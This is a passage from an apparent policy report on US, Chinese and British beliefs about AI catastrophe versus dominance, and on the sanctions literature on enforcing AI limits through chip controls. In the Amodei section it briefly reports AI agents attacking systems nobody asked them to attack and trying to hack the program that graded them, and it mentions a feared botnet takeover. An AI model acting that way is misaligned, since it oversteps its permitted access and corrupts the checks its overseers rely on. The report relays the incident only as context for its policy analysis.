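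Trump's view of catastrophe is clearer. In the same September remarks he allowed that "we could put guardrails", then complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report on that month's summit, describes him as repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity. This is a claim about probability, and someone can agree that losing control of a superintelligence would be terrible but still ignore the danger because they don't expect it to happen.

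His administration has nevertheless negotiated with China about AI accidents. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks the weekend before, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Some observers likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

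The channel is weak evidence of a catastrophe belief. A government that feared runaway AI would want to hear quickly about an escaped system, but one that feared only its rival would also want a hotline, so that neither side mistook an accident for an attack. Neither announcement mentioned a limit on training or a penalty. Before the summit, the China scholar Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and that the two presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which is roughly what they did.

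The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the whole technology. This report uses superintelligence in a much narrower sense. The Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, has almost the same wording but calls the technology AI throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A reader who saw only the American text might think that the two presidents had discussed a halt to superintelligence, when they had agreed to exchange views about AI.

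Four days after the White House announced the summit's results, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration asked for audits, so it presumably accepts that something could go wrong. But it left the companies to manage the danger themselves, which a government expecting a disaster on the scale of a war would be unlikely to do.

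Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Someone who holds the dominance belief and fears Chinese dominance would oppose a ban that bound only American developers, because it would give up the American lead while Chinese projects continued. Support for the bill therefore suggests a catastrophe belief, or the view that nobody, including an American company, should hold so much power.

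### Dario Amodei's conditional slowdown

Two essays by Anthropic's Dario Amodei express both beliefs. He doesn't speak for any government, but Chinese officials answered the first essay as though it were American policy. The terms of that essay show how a fear of catastrophe can come with a condition about rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He also cited a recent incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei expressed a catastrophe belief in worrying that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire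 internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and The Patriot Post reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind followed.

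Amodei explicitly tied the slowdown to the American lead, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports the condition that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warned that if they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

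Under this condition, if American companies were eight months ahead, they could spend a total of eight extra months on safety before any further delay put China in front. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two", which is at least four months more than that lead would allow. The companies could make up the difference by lengthening their lead or by persuading China to slow down too, and Amodei wants both. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

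The United States may be able to slow down for longer than its lead suggests. The American government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. If Chinese developers do rely heavily on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the gap would close less quickly. But The Patriot Post objects that smugglers can still get chips into China, Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, and spies can steal finished models. Any of these would shorten the lead during a slowdown.

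In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause alone even if it falls behind. Amodei's rule would not allow that, however great the fear, because he thinks no unilateral gain in safety would justify losing the lead. His fear of catastrophe therefore doesn't determine policy by itself. He doesn't necessarily care more about dominance than about catastrophe, because he also expects Chinese developers to be less careful, so giving them the lead might not reduce the danger at all.

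Amodei's reasons for opposing a Chinese lead draw on both beliefs. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that the Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are preventing, and that even without an accident they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption that China's AI would remain under the state's control. Amodei mostly answers this in the quoted passage, where he treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate possibilities and objects to both. Bauschard is more persuasive in asking what the lead consists of. A better benchmark score doesn't produce drones, which also require factories, minerals and trained engineers, and China might be ahead in some of these while behind in AI models.

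In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei called a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His priority on keeping democracies ahead therefore depends on his technical judgement that careful developers can keep control of AI.

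Anthropic had been arguing for an American lead for months before its head argued for a slowdown, so the condition about China was not an afterthought. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

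Amodei expects the controls to let the United States negotiate from a position of strength, which leaves open whether he would trade them away later. He does not offer to lift them in return for a verified limit on Chinese training, as a sender whose only aim was to prevent catastrophe could. According to The Patriot Post, he also thinks an international agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, because a country that secretly broke a broad agreement could shift the global balance of power. That worry comes from the dominance belief, and it makes him stricter about verification than someone who feared only accidents. Such a person might accept an imperfect agreement if it reduced the number of dangerous projects.

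### China

Premier Li Qiang presented China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered there. The plan includes safety testing and risk assessment but sets no cap on training, and much of it concerns infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

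Li's warning is closer to a dominance belief than to a catastrophe belief, because he worried about who would hold the technology. It also suits a country that is behind, since shared access to AI would help China catch up and win support from governments that have no prospect of building frontier systems themselves. But the proposal could also make the race less dangerous, because a state that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to race. Either self-interest or restraint could have led Beijing to make the proposal, so it is weak evidence of which one did.

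Xi has spoken more directly about control, saying at the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control. His tone was more cautious than Trump's. A few days earlier, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, had told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Neither remark commits China to a particular limit, but both would make it easier for it to accept one.

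Chinese officials sounded quite different when they responded to Amodei's first essay. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's AI development (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

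The Chinese critics in these reports mostly attack Amodei's motives. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator interviewed by the *Global Times*, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while proposing to slow China down and openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang describes the terms accurately, but a Chinese official who was privately terrified of uncontrolled AI could make the same complaint, because under the plan China would cooperate from a permanently weaker position. The replies therefore show that China rejects an American lead in exchange for safety, but not how much it fears a catastrophe.

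The commerce ministry had weaker grounds for treating the essay as evidence of what the United States is pursuing. Trump had rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted. Amodei and the American government broadly agreed on chip restrictions, but the government had adopted them long before anyone in it discussed pacing AI.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The post is one example of unofficial opinion. Liu expects AI to match his programming skill within a year. He calls the AI race cruel but says he has no choice but to join it, since other companies would build the same systems without him. He fears a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to be one of them. His solution is to supply advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply.

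Liu wants nobody to have a decisive advantage. His remedy, publishing models, would make an agreement harder to enforce, because a developer cannot recall a published model and anyone who obtained a dangerous one could keep using it. This is one person's view, but it shows how an enforcer could misread a Chinese developer. Someone who hates the AI race may still oppose a limit if they think it would leave the technology with the companies they trust least.

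### Britain's call for human control

Prime Minister Andy Burnham stated the catastrophe belief more clearly on 30 November 2026. He called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

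Britain gives up little by asking for this, because it has no realistic chance of winning a race against the United States and China. A limit on both would protect it whether or not they kept control of their systems. A middle power can call for human control because it fears runaway AI, because it fears domination by whoever wins the race, or because it wants a larger part in the negotiations. Burnham's reference to AI improving itself without human direction favours the first explanation. However, his list includes no penalties, and a government can want every country to disclose its risks without being prepared to impose sanctions on one that refuses.

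### Do leaders say what they believe?

Leaders choose arguments that will persuade their audience, and in Washington the race with China has persuaded people for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025. In it, Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan to win it. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, naming Chinese global domination as AI's greatest risk. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, warned in 2026 that slowing American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

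All three stood to gain financially from fewer rules or more government support, so their statements would be useful to them even if they didn't believe them. Politicians also have reasons to make claims they don't believe. A president who wanted fewer regulations for domestic political reasons could justify cutting them by pointing to China, and one who sincerely feared runaway AI might also point to China to get money for safety research through Congress. Companies can benefit from fear of catastrophe too. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules that would burden its competitors.

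People within a government also disagree. Trump dismisses talk of disaster, Sanders wants a ban, and Bessent negotiated the incident channel with China while apparently regarding a Chinese lead in AI as gravely dangerous. Amodei attributes that view to Bessent and shares it. There may therefore be no useful answer to the question of what "the United States" believes. For another state, it matters more which of these people would decide on a penalty, and whether they would still be in office when it had to be carried out. A laggard that accepted a limit because it trusted one administration's fear of catastrophe could later face an administration that cared only about the lead.

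### What do publics want?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. According to its summary, 64% thought that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. By this measure, the American public is much more cautious than the administration.

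The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after adequate tests, and the two groups could disagree about almost any treaty. The question also didn't mention rivals, so a respondent who agreed that developers should wait might change their mind on hearing that Chinese developers would not. Agreeing that a technology should be proven safe is also different from supporting a cutoff of another country's chips, which might raise prices and risk retaliation. A sponsor with a known position may choose questions that favour it, though wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 64% and 5%.

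A survey experiment could test whether these beliefs affect support for enforcement. Researchers would randomly assign half the respondents to read that AI is a race with China, and the other half to read that uncontrolled AI would endanger every country. They would then describe a state that had broken an agreed limit on training and ask whether respondents would support cutting off its chips at a stated cost. For half of each group the offender would be China, and for the other half an ally such as France. If respondents who read about the race supported punishing only China, while those who read about the shared danger supported punishing either country, that would be good evidence that the two beliefs lead to different kinds of enforcement.

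Such an experiment would need a large sample. With 2,000 respondents split into four groups of 500, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for a comparison between two groups. It would be about 9 points for the most important result, whether the gap between China and France differs between the framings. Doubling the sample would reduce the 9-point margin only to about 6 points.

People who read one paragraph in a survey also see no rebuttal. In a real dispute, the target would accuse the enforcer of protecting its own lead, and some politicians in the enforcer's own country would agree. American respondents are also only part of the relevant public. Voters in chip-supplying countries, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, would bear some of the cost of lost sales and might see American motives differently.

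## Do sanctions work better against friends than rivals, and with many senders than one?

Public support may allow a government to impose a penalty, but the penalty succeeds only if the target gives in. The closest evidence on when targets give in comes from several hundred sanctions that states threatened or imposed for reasons unrelated to AI. Political scientists have used these cases to study whether rivals resist pressure more than friends do, and whether a state has more success imposing sanctions with partners than alone.

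### Why rivals concede less

Daniel Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argued that senders and targets consider both the immediate cost of a sanction and how often they expect to be in dispute again, which he called *conflict expectations*. A state that expects many more disputes worries that conceding now will strengthen its opponent or make the state itself look weak next time, while friends worry about this less.

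When two states expect a lot of conflict with each other, the sender is more willing to impose sanctions, because it may welcome even a stalemate that hurts its rival more than itself. But the target is also less willing to give in. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, concludes that states will often sanction their rivals for little gain, and will gain a lot from sanctioning their friends but seldom do it.

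A simplified set of payoffs reproduces this pattern (the notation and numbers are not Drezner's). Suppose a sanction lowers the sender's payoff by S and the target's by T while neither gives way. A concession of size x raises the sender's payoff by x and lowers the target's by x. Each state then subtracts a fraction k of the other's payoff from its own, where k is close to 0 between friends and close to 1 between enemies.

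| Outcome | Sender's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No dispute | 0 | 0 |
| Stalemate | −S + kT | −T + kS |
| Concession of size x | (1 + k)x | −(1 + k)x |

The sender's threat is credible only if the sender prefers a stalemate to no dispute, which requires kT > S. The target will concede rather than endure a stalemate if x ≤ (T − kS)/(1 + k). The results below use T = 10.

| Cost to the sender | Friends (k = 0.2) | Rivals (k = 0.8) |
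|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | Target concedes up to 8.2 | Target concedes up to 5.1 |
| S = 7 | Sender makes no threat | Target concedes up to 2.4 |

These four results match Drezner's predictions of significant, moderate, no and minor concessions. Some demands are hard to divide, as a limit on training might be. If the target would lose 7 by complying with such a demand, the results imply that a friend would comply and a rival would choose stalemate. To make the rival comply, the sender would have to raise the harm from the sanction from 10 to 13.4, whereas 8.6 would be enough for the friend.

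Drezner found statistical support for the model, and his *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) estimates the size of the effect. The sample is 110 cases from a dataset by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott that covers 1914 to 1990, excluding cases that ended through regular military force. Drezner scored each concession from 0 (none) to 4 (complete acceptance of a major demand), and used the two states' earlier relationship, from hostile (1) to cordial (3), as a proxy for conflict expectations.

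Each step towards a cordial relationship raised the predicted concession by 0.37 on the model's underlying scale, which was significant at the 5% level. Each additional percentage point of national income that the sanctions cost the target raised it by 0.21. Replacing a hostile relationship with a cordial one therefore had about the same effect as increasing the target's losses by 3.6% of national income. Few sanctions did that much damage, and the average loss when a sender acted alone was about 1%.

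American efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes in South and North Korea are a good example because in both cases the United States wanted a state to give up a dangerous technology. Drezner judges that the threatened sanctions would have hurt both countries. South Korea did not see the United States as a threat and gave way. North Korea expected so much further conflict that it would not accept all the American demands without large compensation, so the United States offered inducements. The United States also kept its pressure on South Korea quiet until afterwards, but debated sanctions against North Korea in public.

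Comparing sanctions against friends and rivals doesn't isolate the effect of friendship, because a friend may also depend on the sender for its defence. South Korea depended on the United States in this way, so it had more to lose from a quarrel than trade. A state that relied on American protection might accept a limit on AI for the same reason, even if it thought the United States only wanted to stay ahead.

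### Has the finding held up?

*The Sanctions Paradox* also tested the model on Russia's pressure on the other fourteen former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies, but the allies conceded far more. A republic made significant concessions when, and only when, it expected little conflict with Russia and faced no military threat.

Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, repeated the exercise for the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions extensively, but they were considerably less effective, and Drezner's model predicted the outcomes less accurately. Hillebrand and Bervoets tentatively suggest that Russia's earlier successes had made its neighbours eager to find other trading partners and energy supplies. If so, a sender loses some leverage each time it succeeds. Even a friendly government that had once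 given way to a threat over chips would have good reason to look for another supplier.

Other statistical studies disagree about whether sanctions work better against friends. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists some that find sanctions against allies more likely to succeed, some that find no difference, and two that find American sanctions against allies less likely to succeed. The results for rivals are more consistent. Three of the four studies it lists on rivals find that sanctions work less well between antagonists, and the fourth finds no significant effect. The results for rivals are more relevant to AI, because the most important target would probably be a rival of the sender.

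### What a suspected bid for dominance would change

In the simplified payoffs, the size of the concession depends on the target's k, not the sender's. Suppose the sender cares little about relative position (k = 0.2) and wants only to prevent a catastrophe, but the target thinks the sender is seeking dominance, and its own k is 0.8. The target will concede up to 5.1, the same as it would to a sender that really was seeking dominance, so the sender's sincerity helps only if the target believes in it.

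Suspicion of this kind would probably raise conflict expectations. A target that holds a dominance belief may think that stopping its AI programme would leave it at the sender's mercy in every later dispute, an extreme form of the worry Drezner describes. But no study appears to have measured a sender's motive directly and related it to what the target conceded. The large datasets record relationships, demands and costs, so the link between suspected motives and conflict expectations is an inference.

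Some studies of public opinion suggest that the reasons for a sanction matter to the target's public, though governments can ignore their publics. In *Sanctions and target public opinion*, Zarplı (2023) ran a survey experiment in Turkey about recent American sanctions, to test whether people who suspect a hidden agenda are less willing to see their government change its policy. Uncertainty about American intentions reduced support for a change, but only in certain subgroups. *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* found in two surveys in Russia that people reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves.

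The sanctions themselves may also increase suspicion. Love (2025), in *Why Being Sanctioned Changes How You Think*, argues that targets react badly even to sanctions that do them no economic harm, because they see the sanctions as a sign that the sender is an enemy. Drezner's model treats conflict expectations as fixed before the dispute begins, which he acknowledges may be wrong. If Love is right, starting with a mild penalty and slowly increasing it might make the target less willing to concede at each step.

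Appearing to have better motives would probably make the least difference between established rivals. Drezner thinks diplomacy and rhetoric can change expectations of future conflict "only at the margins". Those expectations (k) are already high between the United States and China, so a sincere American fear of catastrophe might win few extra concessions. It could matter more with a target like India or Brazil, which has less reason to expect repeated conflict with Washington.

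All these studies measure concessions, but a cut-off can also work by denying the target something it needs. A sender with a dominance belief might be satisfied if a rival conceded nothing but trained its systems more slowly for lack of chips. A sender with a catastrophe belief would be less satisfied, because the rival could keep training with the chips it already had and might cut back on safety to make up time. This sender needs the target to stop, so rivals' reluctance to concede is a bigger problem for it.

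### Why did broad coalitions do worse?

Early research found that recruiting more senders didn't make sanctions work better. At least four studies based on the data of Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott concluded that successful sanctions involved the least cooperation among senders. This is surprising because a rival that holds out against one sender would seem to have more reason to give in to a broad coalition, which leaves it with fewer other suppliers and is harder to dismiss as one country's attempt to get ahead.

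This happened even though the coalitions did more economic damage. In Drezner's sample, a sender acting alone disrupted on average 18% of the target's trade, while the broadest coalitions disrupted 56%. The average cost to the target rose from 1.0% to 3.6% of its national income. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, likewise argue that multilateral sanctions can do more economic damage yet often achieve less politically.

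Drezner considered three explanations. Senders might look for partners mainly in the most serious disputes, where the target would resist anyway. Partners might be able to agree only on a rigid principle, such as complete withdrawal from occupied territory, and so be unable to compromise. Or partners might drop out, in which case the target would do better to wait.

He found little support for the first two. Neither a territorial dispute nor a hostile relationship between sender and target was significantly associated with broader cooperation. Disputes about sovereignty, which are the most likely to involve a rigid principle, did not last significantly longer than other disputes, and international organisations were not significantly more likely to back the sanctions.

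The third explanation did better. With economic damage held constant, each step up a four-point scale of cooperation reduced the predicted concession by 0.59 if no international organisation backed the sanctions, and raised it by 0.32 if one did. When the greater damage that coalitions do is added back using Drezner's coefficients, the predicted concession is about 1.3 lower for the broadest coalitions without an organisation than for a sender acting alone, and about 1.0 higher for the broadest coalitions with one. The second figure is a little larger than the difference of 0.74 between a cordial and a hostile target. Both coalition estimates are uncertain, because only 10 of the 110 cases involved the broadest cooperation and organisations backed the sanctions in only 24.

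The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how a coalition can collapse. President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters (Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community) promised to limit their own sales and not exploit the embargo. The Soviet Union then offered Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina withdrew within days and signed a five-year agreement in April. Australia and then Canada also increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

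The grain exporters who undercut the embargo on the Soviet Union were free-riding on each other, and they could do so without changing their minds about the invasion of Afghanistan. Governments that all feared uncontrolled AI might also sell chips once one of them had started. Because advanced chips have so few suppliers, a single defector could do more damage than Argentina did to the grain embargo.

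According to Drezner, an international organisation makes defection less likely in several ways. It can channel compensation to members with heavy losses, like that given to Jordan and Turkey for sanctioning Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each member that the others are keeping to the sanctions. A leader under pressure from exporters at home can answer that abandoning the sanctions would damage an organisation the country needs for other purposes.

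But an organisation's backing isn't enough to make sanctions work. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed the most widely supported sanctions in modern history. They cost Iraq about half its pre-war national income, but Iraq did not withdraw until the coalition used force. Drezner contrasts this with a case from 1991, when the United States refused to guarantee $10 billion in loans to Israel unless it froze the building of new settlements. The United States acted alone and did far less damage, yet a new Israeli government accepted its terms the following year.

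### What newer data say about coalitions

In 2009 Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan reversed the early finding, using a new dataset called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) to show that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. TIES then contained 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, about eight times as many as Drezner's sample, and included threats that senders never carried out. It also includes ordinary trade disputes, such as quarrels over beef, which are easier to settle than a dispute about national survival. The result therefore favors coalitions in general, but it is weaker evidence about a coalition that tries to stop a major power from building superintelligence.

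Their results also supported a theory in which the value of partners depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. If the senders want only one thing, they can usually agree on whether an offer from the target is good enough. If they want several, the target may be able to divide them by offering each sender what it cares about most. An institution can prevent this by setting a common position. On this theory, a coalition that demanded only a training limit would hold together better than one that also demanded trade concessions or changes in human rights policy. A sender that used an AI agreement to pursue its other quarrels with a rival would weaken the coalition and confirm the rival's suspicions.

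Results like these can change when a researcher adds or removes a variable, so Bapat and colleagues took 18 proposed causes of success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution predicted success robustly for both threats and imposed sanctions. Having several senders did not, and neither did an alliance between sender and target. This fits Drezner's view that more senders alone don't help much, though partners may still be necessary to make the costs severe.

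The type of institution matters too. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions*, Bryan Early describes a study with Robert Spice of 164 sanctions episodes between 1950 and 2002. When the European Union or the Arab League imposed sanctions, membership stopped states from increasing their trade with the target, but membership of the United Nations or the larger regional organisations in Africa and the Americas did not have this effect. Early and Spice think small organisations can watch their members more closely and are more likely to agree that sanctions are necessary.

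That is encouraging for a chip cut-off, since the few governments that control the supply could form a small group. But those governments would mostly be American allies, and a state outside the group might well see it as an alliance against China. The United Nations would look less partisan, but its members have more often traded with targets despite its sanctions.

Institutional backing may also protect senders from retaliation. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens used TIES data for 1945 to 2005 to study when targets respond within a year with sanctions of their own. Targets rarely retaliated against senders with larger economies than theirs. Without institutional backing, the chance of retaliation was 1.0% for a sender whose economy was more than a hundred times the size of the target's, and 12.2% for a sender whose economy was less than a third of the target's size. For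 senders in the smaller group that had institutional backing, the chance was 1.7%.

In 2015, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States over its rules for labelling meat. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined, but the United States did not retaliate, and officials argued for repealing the rules to restore compliance. The United States had agreed in advance to the procedure that authorised the sanctions. An AI agreement would need a similar procedure if its smaller members were to enforce it against the United States or China. But it is much more doubtful whether a great power would accept such a ruling about its security.

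Mertens's main estimates rest on only 73 cases of retaliation. Organisations might also prefer to back sanctions that are unlikely to provoke retaliation. Mertens tried to allow for this by modelling the organisations' support and the target's response together, and the result held.

### What approval tells other states

An international body could also help by persuading other states that the sender's aims are limited. Mertens thinks this is one reason targets retaliate less against sanctions with institutional backing. Drezner, however, concluded that international organisations hold coalitions together by reassuring members about each other, and that cooperation by itself does not make sanctions more legitimate.

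The theory of how approval persuades outsiders comes mainly from research on the UN Security Council and military force. Alexander Thompson argued in 2006 that a powerful state has good reason to seek the Council's approval even when it could act alone. The Council's members have varied interests, and some would object to a war of conquest. If the Council approves an intervention, foreign leaders can infer that its aims are limited, and foreign publics can infer that it is probably reasonable. Thompson's main example was the American decision to seek the Council's approval before fighting Iraq in 1991.

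Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that Council approval has this effect because governments treat it as a conventional sign that a superpower is staying within acceptable limits, and treat its absence as a warning. On this view, governments don't have to think the Council is fair or legally impartial, and a Council decision on AI could reassure third states even if they knew its members had bargained over it for selfish reasons.

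Terrence Chapman's work adds that approval is more informative when it comes from a body that is reluctant to give it. Suppose a third state thinks it equally likely that a sender fears catastrophe and that it wants dominance. A sceptical body would approve 60% of sanctions motivated by fear of catastrophe but only 10% of those motivated by dominance. If it approves, the third state should raise its estimate that the sender fears catastrophe from 50% to 86%. A body made up of the sender's allies might approve 95% and 85% respectively, and its approval should raise the estimate only to 53%. Refusal by the allies would be more damaging than refusal by the sceptics, though. It would lower the estimate to 25%, compared with 31%. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

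A sender that wants to reassure outsiders therefore needs the approval of states that don't usually support it. Endorsements from South Africa and Indonesia would do more to reassure India about a chip cut-off than endorsements from the Netherlands and Japan. China's endorsement of a penalty against a third country would be strong evidence that the United States was not using the agreement to get ahead of China, but weaker evidence that the two were not protecting a joint monopoly. The same limitation would apply to the council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

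The Security Council could not approve sanctions against the United States or China, because each has a veto. Any of the five permanent members could also veto sanctions against a friend. The Council's refusal would be weak evidence of the sender's motives, because a member might cast the same veto whether or not the danger was real. A sender that genuinely feared an urgent danger might also be unable to wait for approval. An AI agreement with its own body and a different voting rule could avoid the veto, but a great power might not join on those terms.

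### Could the choice of cases explain these results?

Senders don't choose their targets or partners at random, so the figures may be misleading. If senders seek partners mainly when they expect strong resistance, coalitions will appear less effective than single senders even if partners always help.

Suppose there are 100 easy disputes, in which a sender acting alone succeeds 60% of the time, and 100 hard ones, in which it succeeds 10% of the time. Partners raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points in both kinds. If senders form coalitions in 10 of the easy disputes and 60 of the hard ones, coalitions will succeed 27% of the time and lone senders 45%. Someone who compared only these overall rates would wrongly conclude that partners make success less likely.

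Drezner tested whether coalitions form more often in hard cases. They were not significantly more common in territorial disputes or against hostile targets, but in the same regression, cooperation was significantly broader when another government was helping the target, which is one sign of a hard case. His estimates of success control for outside help, so that help alone can't explain the coalitions' poor record. But they don't control for the target's determination, which nobody can observe directly, so hard cases may still explain part of the early finding that coalitions do poorly.

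The comparison of friends with rivals has a similar problem, which Drezner's own theory predicts. In the simplified example, when the cost to the sender is 7, it threatens a rival but not a friend. The only concession by a friend is therefore 8.2, while the two concessions by rivals average 3.8. When the cost to the sender is the same, a friend concedes 8.2 and a rival 5.1, so nearly a third of the apparent difference comes from the sender's choice of disputes. A regression can correct for this if costs are measured well, but the costs in these datasets are estimates.

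Easy cases may also end before any sanction begins. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede when threatened. Most successes should then occur at the threat stage, and a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss them. Institutional backing could look useless for the same reason, because if it makes threats especially effective, the sanctions an organisation has to impose will mostly be against the most stubborn targets.

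The TIES data include threats, so they can be used to check for this selection effect. Bapat and colleagues analysed 664 cases that began with a threat and, separately, 510 imposed sanctions. Institutions improved the chance of success in both groups, so the result is unlikely to come only from the choice of which threats to carry out. Selection may also be weaker than the theory implies. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi found little evidence that senders and targets behave as the bargaining model predicts. If targets often misjudge threats, many easy cases will still reach the sanctions stage.

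No dataset includes disputes that never led to a threat of sanctions. A government might keep its training runs below an agreed limit because it expected to lose its chips otherwise, and nobody would record this as a success for sanctions. If an AI agreement worked well, its record might consist mostly of the few cases where deterrence failed.

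## How have China and third states read US chip controls?

Most of the disputes in those datasets had nothing to do with AI. The American controls on advanced chips are the closest observed case of AI restrictions that a state has justified mainly by competition, although they do not enforce an agreement. Since October 2022, other governments have had to respond to restrictions from a country that openly wants to stay ahead.

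### What the United States said it wanted

Jake Sullivan, then President Joe Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning in a speech three weeks before the first rules, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it only had to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He also said export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. Russia, for example, had in his account resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. He did not mention any danger from AI that China and the United States might share.

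Like Trump's talk of winning, this may be weaker than a dominance belief, because Sullivan did not say the lead would become permanent. He also wanted to lead in biotechnology and clean energy. After leaving office, he summarised the strategy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", and thought it could survive the arrival of very powerful AI.

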